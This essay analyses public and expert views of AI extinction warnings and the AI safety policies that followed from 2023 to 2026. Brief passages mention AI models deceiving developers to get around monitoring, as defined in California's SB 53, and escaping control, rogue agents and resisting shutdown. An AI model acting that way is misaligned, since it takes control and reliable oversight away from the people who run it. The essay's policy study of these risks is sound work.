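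Public support for an essay is weak evidence of a secret deal, and nobody had announced a binding limit. But the plaintiffs identified a real difficulty. They objected to a private agreement among competitors, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. In Tan's model, a developer that slows down alone merely gives the lead to someone else, so developers in a race have little reason to choose that lawful option.

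The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, took the danger seriously. He said AI "will quickly spin out of human control and could kill us all" if private deals between powerful companies governed its safety. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, also objected to the companies' power. He said there was "no world" in which he would grant them an exemption, because he feared they would use it to collude and stifle competition.

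That fear is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could protect the companies' positions whether or not their concern was sincere. A waiver might also achieve little. Tan argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work, since each developer would still have the same reason to race. A company could also take the lead by quietly breaking the agreement. Outside evaluators might catch that company but couldn't punish it. A law that set the same limits for every developer would avoid the antitrust problem and could carry penalties, but Congress would have to pass it.

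## Do the public and AI researchers dismiss the warnings?

Polls suggest that most Americans would support members of Congress who wanted to pass such a law. Most also don't think the warnings are marketing. Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, days after Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown. About half said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Only 26% said the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products look more powerful or important.

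Those answers don't mean that people trust AI companies. At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and only 3% had a lot. In May, CBS News (2026) and the pollster YouGov had asked 2,064 adults what AI companies were trying to do. The two most common answers, at 78% each, were giving themselves more power and replacing human workers, though 71% also said the companies were trying to advance science and medicine.

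Many people therefore seem to distrust the speakers but believe the warning, which is reasonable if they think the warning is bad for business. The two answers in the Politico poll also overlap, because someone who agrees with Serazio that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell shares could have picked either. The poll is no evidence that the executives are sincere, since hardly any respondents know them.

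### How worried people are

Between about a quarter and three-quarters of Americans fear that AI could end humanity, depending on how pollsters ask. The lowest recent figure comes from a poll by the magazine The Argument, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and the highest from Quinnipiac. An October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), falls in between.

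| Poll | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025, from SmarterArticles | 1,770 adults | 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI |
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September 2026, from The Express Tribune | 2,064 adults, margin of error ±2.2 points | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity |
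| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival |

The differences come mostly from how the questions are worded. A person can be concerned about a 2% chance of extinction without thinking it likely, so a question about concern will always get a higher number than one about likelihood. The 63% in the Politico poll combines the 26% who called the risk moderate, the 20% who called it significant and the 17% who said "almost certain". Taken literally, that last group is far more pessimistic than Hinton or Amodei and close to Yudkowsky. It is hard to believe that one American in six holds that view, and many of them were more likely expressing alarm. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) overstates these results, because a person who sees a moderate risk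 may not be terrified.

The September warnings do not seem to have created this mood. In February 2026, 63% of adults already thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September, after the summer's break-ins and Coxon's resignation, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question, and 64% said AI was developing too fast, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The two polls aren't strictly comparable, since 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure. But Quinnipiac also found little change between March and September when it asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives.

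Americans have become more politically divided over the dangers of AI. In 2023, similar shares of liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) feared that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. President Trump has championed AI and played down the danger, which may explain much of the gap, though the polls can't establish that.

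### What people want done

Most Americans support safety rules for AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. An August survey described in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. The gap was small even though Republicans had overtaken Democrats since late 2024 in trusting AI to act in the public interest.

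Support for a pause is weaker and depends on which alternatives a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. When the Politico poll offered a choice between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. A politician could fairly claim public backing for slower development, but would have less evidence of backing for a moratorium.

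Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, but most also doubt that it can do so effectively. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% the year before. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67% of the people in Pew's February survey had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. A smaller share, 59%, doubted that companies would develop it responsibly. Neither party has benefited from the public's concern. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither Democrats nor Republicans on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better at handling it.

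### Worry without priority

Few people consider AI a top political concern. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named it as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of those two issues.

These figures suggest that expecting AI to wipe out humanity makes a voter barely more likely to treat it as a leading issue. If 27% of voters expect extinction and 25% expect it without ranking AI in their top two issues, only about 2% expect it and rank AI that high. That is about one in fourteen of those who expect extinction. Since 6% of all voters prioritize AI, the remaining 4% or so come from the other 73% of voters, or about one in eighteen of them. These ratios are rough because the percentages are rounded.

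Each month, Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list of answers. From January to July 2026, the share who mentioned the advance of computers or technology was 1% in April and rounded to zero in every other month. In July, 28% of the 1,200 adults interviewed named the government or poor leadership, and 12% named immigration. Some people who worry about AI probably answered "jobs", but only 1% to 3% gave that answer in any month. All of these interviews took place before the September warnings.

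By the midterm elections in November, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's top issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That left roughly three in ten for all other issues.

By contrast, about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and respondents did not have to choose between these priorities. A poll that makes people choose gives a better idea of which issues they would vote on.

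Lakshya Jain, who runs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger remains theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. If he is right, the 6% could grow very quickly. The comparison is limited, though, because voters could trace the end of *Roe* to a single court decision, and they might not be able to trace harm from AI so easily.

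SmarterArticles points to another apparent contradiction, that many Americans must be using a technology they think may destroy them. In the October 2025 survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But one person who gives up ChatGPT loses a useful tool and does nothing to prevent extinction. AI companies say they are in the same position, though far less is at stake in one person's choice.

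### What AI researchers think

AI researchers know the technology better than the public does, and they disagree more sharply about where it is heading. The best-known survey of them, now mainly of historical interest, is from October 2023, when the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

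Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and those with strong fears may have been more willing to answer. The 5% figure was also a hurried guess by specialists in building AI, who have no particular record of forecasting its effects. Even so, the survey made it hard to argue that only executives and a few eccentrics took the danger seriously.

Later surveys are smaller or ask about other things. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that a system with almost any goal would have reason to resist shutdown and gather resources. The least worried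 experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. They may be less worried because they don't know the arguments, or they may not have read the arguments because they find the subject silly.

Other results give sceptics more support. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 56% of 1,013 American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, against 17% of the public. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought, roughly as Newport does, that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. All of these researchers answered before the advances and break-ins of 2026, and their answers may well be different now.

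#### Why they disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found little sign that the two sides disagree because they care about different things. They used a group of language models to analyze arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of interviews with scientists and technology executives. For each conclusion a guest reached, the models listed the premises, including unspoken ones, and sorted them into definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

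The guests reached 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones about existential risk. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and judged that the two truly contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The figure was 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships. The disputes about existential risk came mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect.

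LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both think extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they differ over how fast capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects danger to arrive gradually and defences to keep up, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulative messages from other AIs much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence for ever would be like writing the most complex software in history and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a mistake.

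Evidence could settle much of this disagreement, which is more encouraging than a clash of values, but it may not arrive in time. If Yampolskiy is right that failures are irreversible, the decisive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. The podcast's guests are not a random sample of researchers, and the study analyses what people said in public, so it can't show whether anybody was insincere.

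Discussion doesn't seem to close the gap either, so legislators who wait for the experts to agree will probably wait a long time. In a project that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent weeks arguing and reading each other's best material. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

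### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Critics such as Calo and Baker say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose an analysis to suit the results.

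Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Everyone then rated how much various dangers worried them. If the critics were right, people who had just read about catastrophe should have worried less about bias and misinformation.

Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made study participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Whatever they had read, they worried much more about present harms. Quinnipiac's September poll found a similar pattern. After a summer of news about rogue AI agents, 52% of Americans were still more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own.

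This is strong evidence against one version of the distraction claim, that fear of extinction makes people worry less about other harms. But Calo's argument was about money and attention, which are limited in a way that worry is not. A participant can tick "very worried" for every item, but a newspaper has only one front page and a legislative committee has only so many days for hearings. Reading a few headlines in an online survey is also very different from reading years of coverage.

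Testing the claim about institutions would require tracking news coverage, research funding and bills before and after prominent warnings. Erich Grunewald made a rough attempt in December 2023, looking at policy, web searches, social media followings and donations after that year's surge of interest in existential risk. He concluded that the surge probably hadn't reduced attention to current harms. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because interest in everything about AI was growing after ChatGPT, and attention to current harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction.

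### What a false alarm costs

People who warn of catastrophe also risk losing credibility if their warnings turn out to be wrong. Disaster researchers have studied whether repeated false alarms have this effect.

The evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that people were more likely to die in places with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the local rate of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found less effect with hurricanes. In 1996 officials ordered people on the Carolina coast to leave before Hurricane Bertha and again, less than two months later, before Hurricane Fran. An unnecessary evacuation for Bertha had little influence on what residents did before Fran. People may tolerate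 an occasional false alarm about a storm they could see on the news, but stop responding to sirens when most of them are false alarms.

AI warnings don't closely resemble either case. Residents find out within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, so they can learn how reliable the sirens are. Extinction warnings have no such record, and a precaution that works can make a true warning look false. The low number of attacks using flaws that Anthropic found could be an example of this.

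More specific predictions can fail visibly. In 2016 Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists. The mistake doesn't seem to have reduced his audience, though it was about jobs and he made it long before he became known for warnings. Christiano's forecast also has a deadline, the end of 2029. If AI has not taken over by then, his "coin flip" will not have been wrong, since events with even odds often don't happen, but many people will surely say that it was.

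Climate campaigners have had the same problem. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate apocalypse in *Apocalypse now?* (2021) and found that the dates of 48 had already passed. They argued that such failures damage trust in science, although a list of failed predictions doesn't measure lost trust.

Polls show no general loss of credibility for AI warnings. Between 2023 and 2026, concern that AI could end humanity rose among liberals and stayed about level among conservatives, even though the pause letter had been ignored and humanity had survived. Lost credibility is easier to see among commentators. Marcus, for example, cited the false alarm over GPT-2 as a reason to distrust the mostly accurate warning about Mythos seven years later.

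Giving probabilities may limit the damage from false alarms. In laboratory experiments that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published in 2015, volunteers decided whether to treat roads before a possible frost. Cutting false alarms made them only slightly more willing to follow advice. Telling them the probability of frost helped more, because a 30% forecast doesn't look like a mistake when no frost comes. Christiano and Hinton already give probabilities. But the volunteers could learn what 30% meant over many simulated nights, and people have no such repeated experience to teach them what a probability of the end of the world means.

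## What policy followed the warnings between 2023 and mid-2026?

The 2023 warnings had some effect on policy. Five months after the extinction statement, ministers from 28 countries met in England to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, and by 2026 California had a law in force that lists loss of control among those dangers. But most of the measures that followed make developers promise or disclose something, and very few restrict what developers may build or release.

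### Bletchley, the safety institutes and company promises

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 has an unusually clear link to the warnings. Days before it opened, British prime minister Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech and said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. The United States, China and the other countries that signed the summit's declaration agreed that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration didn't require them to do anything, so it belongs at level 1, attention.

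Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute at about the same time, and leading companies agreed to let governments test new models. Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. Both have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Even so, the British institute's tests supplied the best independent evidence about Claude Mythos. The British government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025.

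Companies made their own promises (level 3). In July 2023, seven of them told the White House that they would test their models for dangers, including a model's ability to copy itself. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further, promising to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a set threshold.

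That is close to the pause letter's proposal, except that each company chose its own threshold and faced no penalty for ignoring it. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislature later credited the major developers with making such frameworks normal practice but added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI laws).

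### Biden's order, and its revocation

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that was the first American measure to make disclosure compulsory. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any known model had used, had to tell the government and share safety test results. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception, so the people who drafted it had clearly heard the warnings. The order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

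This was a level 4 measure, a legal duty to disclose, but it lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as Mondaq notes, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have made the reports regular. A president can cancel a predecessor's order without the vote in Congress needed to repeal a law.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the most ambitious American bill of the period, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training began, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. From 2026, they would also have had to hire an outside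 auditor every year.

The central clause would have forbidden a developer to release a model, or to use it for anything except training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. This would have been a level 5 law, a legal limit on release, but it set no limit on how capable a model could be. A developer that took reasonable care could have gone on training larger models.

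The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous and would give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, even when the system was not used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

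The complaint about settings makes sense for biased hiring software, which does harm only when somebody uses it to hire people. It makes less sense for a model that could help build a weapon or escape its developer's control, because that danger depends mainly on what the model can do. The complaint about size is also hard to see as decisive, since a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped the ban on risky releases.

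Money probably mattered more. In his veto message, Newsom noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Earlier that month he had said the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", CBS News reported.

The veto message is also some evidence against the distraction claim. In it, Newsom rejected the bill about catastrophe but reported signing more than a dozen others, in the previous thirty days, on "specific, known risks". If talk of catastrophe crowds out laws on present harms, California in 2024 should have been a good place to see it happen.

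### The turn against regulation in 2025

The Paris summit in February 2025 achieved less than Bletchley had as a response to warnings of catastrophe. The French hosts renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and the American vice president, JD Vance, told attendees that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain both refused to sign the final declaration. Vance feared rules that would hold back the industry, while the British government said the text didn't properly address national security.

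Congress fought over whether states could regulate AI at all. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

This vote mattered because it left states free to pass their own laws. It created no new duty for any developer, so it has no place on the scale of policy effect. It was also not clearly a victory for the people warning about extinction, because the senators who led the opposition talked mostly about protecting children, artists and the rights of states.

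After two attempts at a moratorium failed, according to Farmer, Trump tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws and threatened to withhold some federal grants from states that had them. But the law firm Baker Botts stresses that the order "does not itself preempt, repeal, or invalidate any state AI law".

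Six months later, the threat had achieved little. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) found no sign that the White House had sued a state or withheld money under the order, and reported that legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before. However, the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado over its algorithmic discrimination law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The administration had thus intervened against a law on present harms, while the new safety laws in California and New York stood.

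The federal alternative was still a draft. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In exchange, it would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the bill did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", and leading members of both parties attacked it within days. The draft stayed at level 2, formal proposals, throughout this period. A later Senate draft, described in September in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), was considerably stronger.

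### The state disclosure laws

#### SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him, and Wiener wrote SB 53 around their recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main provisions require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. When these developers release a new model, they must also publish a summary of the risks they found.

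No other American law has a better documented link to the warnings than California's SB 53. Its findings list "loss of control" alongside hacking and biological attacks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes the extinction statement and notes that company heads had signed it. The committee also admitted that experts disagreed about the danger. It said that early rules might prove unnecessary, but that waiting for better evidence might leave no time to act.

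According to the same analysis, the bill is "very light-touch", and to get it passed, its supporters dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company in the top tier.

They also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident, which a developer must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens lives. Loss of control now counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore lose control of a model and not have to report it because no one was hurt. That is a serious gap in a law meant to give early notice of such failures. The public would learn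 little from the reports anyway, because they are exempt from the state's public records law and officials will publish only anonymized summaries.

SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework says it won't release a model above a certain level of danger, releasing one violates the law. But the company can change the framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

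#### New York and Illinois

New York came closer to a real limit. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, a week after Trump's order against state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025), on condition that legislators amend it.

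The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that they also removed the annual audits and special whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Much of the final text copies California's law, but New York requires critical incidents to be reported within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days, and its financial regulator can add reporting rules.

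Read literally, the final law bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a fee. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) shows that a company can easily meet this condition, since the statement covers names, addresses and major owners, not the model's safety. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state began accepting registrations in November.

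The RAISE Act is plainly about catastrophe. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, contrasts it with most state AI laws, which deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers. By June 2026, legislators in a third state, Illinois, had almost unanimously passed a similar bill, which also requires an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies. It has since become law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026) and takes effect in 2027.

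In both California and New York, legislators voted to ban unreasonably dangerous releases, but a governor blocked the ban or had it removed. The warnings persuaded more politicians than you would guess from the final laws.

### Europe and China

The European Union imposes the broadest binding duties. Under the AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must document them. If a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the company must also test the model, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

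The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021 without any of these duties. Legislators added them after the release of ChatGPT, while the 2023 warnings were in the news, and the preamble mentions "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The timing and wording suggest that the warnings had some influence, but the same legislators were also worried about copyright, discrimination and disinformation, and ChatGPT alone might have led them to cover general-purpose models.

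Enforcement has come slowly. The code of practice that tells companies how to comply was due in May 2025 and appeared in July. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, when it could also begin requiring companies to restrict or withdraw a model. This power comes close to level 5, but it applies to particular models and doesn't limit in advance what companies may develop.

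In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a longer delay, until as late as December 2027, for the Act's separate rules on "high-risk" uses such as hiring. The Associated Press found a similar retreat in American states, where legislators had given up on broader bills about bias after governors called them too onerous. Fear of burdening the industry explains these retreats better than distraction does, because governors weakened the catastrophe bills at the same time and for much the same reason. Supporters of the distraction claim could still fairly cite both cases, since rules on present harms did stall after prominent warnings of catastrophe.

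China restricts the release of AI more directly than either. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government if the AI could influence public opinion. This is a level 5 rule in form, but its purpose is largely political, and providers must uphold "core socialist values". The rules exempt systems not offered to the public in China, so they don't stop anyone from training a more capable model. Chinese concern about loss of control appears mostly in a nonbinding official safety framework from 2024, revised in 2025.

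### The response to Claude Mythos

The White House responded faster to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos than it had to three years of open letters. Within a month, officials were discussing safety tests for new models, and Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said that companies should release future models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The comparison was remarkable from an administration that had cancelled Biden's AI order, because a drug company can't sell a drug until the regulator approves it.

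The order Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. He had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but withdrew it because he feared it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version asks developers to submit certain models for government review 30 days before release, but they can refuse. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order disclaims any power to create licences or permits for AI models. This puts it at level 3, a step below the order Trump had revoked seventeen months earlier.

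Mondaq names the hacking abilities of Mythos and an OpenAI model as the catalyst for the June order. Those abilities very likely explain the order's timing, but Mythos may not have started the work. A source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said a related framework for testing AI used by government was under way before Mythos appeared. Officials were responding to the danger of people using AI to hack banks and government networks, so the order is poor evidence that they had accepted the larger warning about AI escaping control.

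The European Commission also sought access to Mythos, and announced an agreement with Anthropic to get it on 1 June, according to PPC Land. The Commission needed the company's consent because its own enforcement powers did not begin until August.

On 12 June, ten days after signing a voluntary order, the Trump administration imposed the strictest measure of the period. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for everyone.

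The government did not publish the directive or its reasons. Anthropic said officials were worried about a way around the safeguards that stop people from using Fable 5 for hacking, a problem the company considered minor. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department probably relied on a 2018 law that lets it tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chip equipment to China, but it had never used them so broadly. The article also reports speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, since the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February.

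The directive shows that the US government could stop the release of a frontier model within hours, using a law that Congress had passed for other purposes. It is weak evidence that warnings of catastrophe change policy, because the government's stated worry was hacking and its real motive is uncertain. The directive also set no standard for other developers to follow, and it left Anthropic free to keep training stronger models.

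### How far the measures went

The largest group of measures reached level 4, a legal duty to disclose, and some of these laws add modest duties to manage risk. Only the European and Californian duties were in force in June 2026. The measures that reached level 5 were China's registration rules and the directive against Anthropic, and neither was mainly a response to warnings of extinction.

No law in the United States, the European Union or China limits how capable a model developers may train. The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations only determine which companies have extra duties. American controls on chip exports make it harder for Chinese companies to train large models, but the US government introduced them in 2022, before the main warnings, and justified them mostly by citing China's military use of AI.

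| Measure | Date | Level | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on generative AI | August 2023 | 5, for public release only | In force |
| White House and Seoul company commitments | July 2023, May 2024 | 3 | Voluntary |
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | 4 | Revoked January 2025 |
| Bletchley declaration | November 2023 | 1 | Not binding; the British and US institutes survive under new names |
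| California's SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | 2; would have been 5 | Vetoed |
| Paris summit declaration | February 2025 | 1 | Not binding; the US and Britain did not sign |
| Senate vote against a moratorium on state AI laws | July 2025 | None | States can still pass AI laws |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4, plus duties to reduce risk | In force; older models have until August 2027 |
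| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | 4 | In force since January 2026 |
| Trump's order against state AI laws | December 2025 | None; opposes state rules | State laws remain valid |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | 4, after losing a level 5 ban | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed by legislators by June 2026 | 4, plus audits | Enacted; starts in 2027 |
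| Trump's order on frontier models | June 2026 | 3 | Voluntary |
| House draft on catastrophic risks | June 2026 | 2 | Not law |
| Export directive against Anthropic | June 2026 | 5, for one company | Anthropic has since released newer Fable and Mythos models |

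## When does an alarming event change policy?

Political scientists know well that governments often neglect a problem for years and then act quickly after an event draws their attention to it. The White House's quick reaction to Claude Mythos fits this pattern. Many people who worry about AI therefore hope for a "warning shot", an event short of catastrophe that shows the danger is real. Others think governments would not make good use of one.

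### Policy windows and focusing events

The American political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known theory of these bursts in 1984. He described three "streams" that run through politics more or less independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to believe they should fix. In the policy stream, experts work out proposals, often years before anybody in power wants them. The politics stream includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. When all three come together, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains that a crisis can open a window, and so can "policy entrepreneurs", Kingdon's term for people who already have a proposal and look for a chance to attach it to a problem.

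The streams didn't meet for California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener had a detailed proposal and a legislature willing to pass it, but he had no AI disaster to point to, and the governor was worried about the bill's effect on the industry.

Kingdon based his theory largely on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s. According to a student summary on MIT OpenCourseWare, he found that crises mattered more in transport than in health, partly because transport crises had more concentrated effects. A plane crash can kill a hundred people at once, while a bad hospital system harms patients one at a time. He also found that powerful symbols and personal experiences mostly strengthened concerns policymakers already had.

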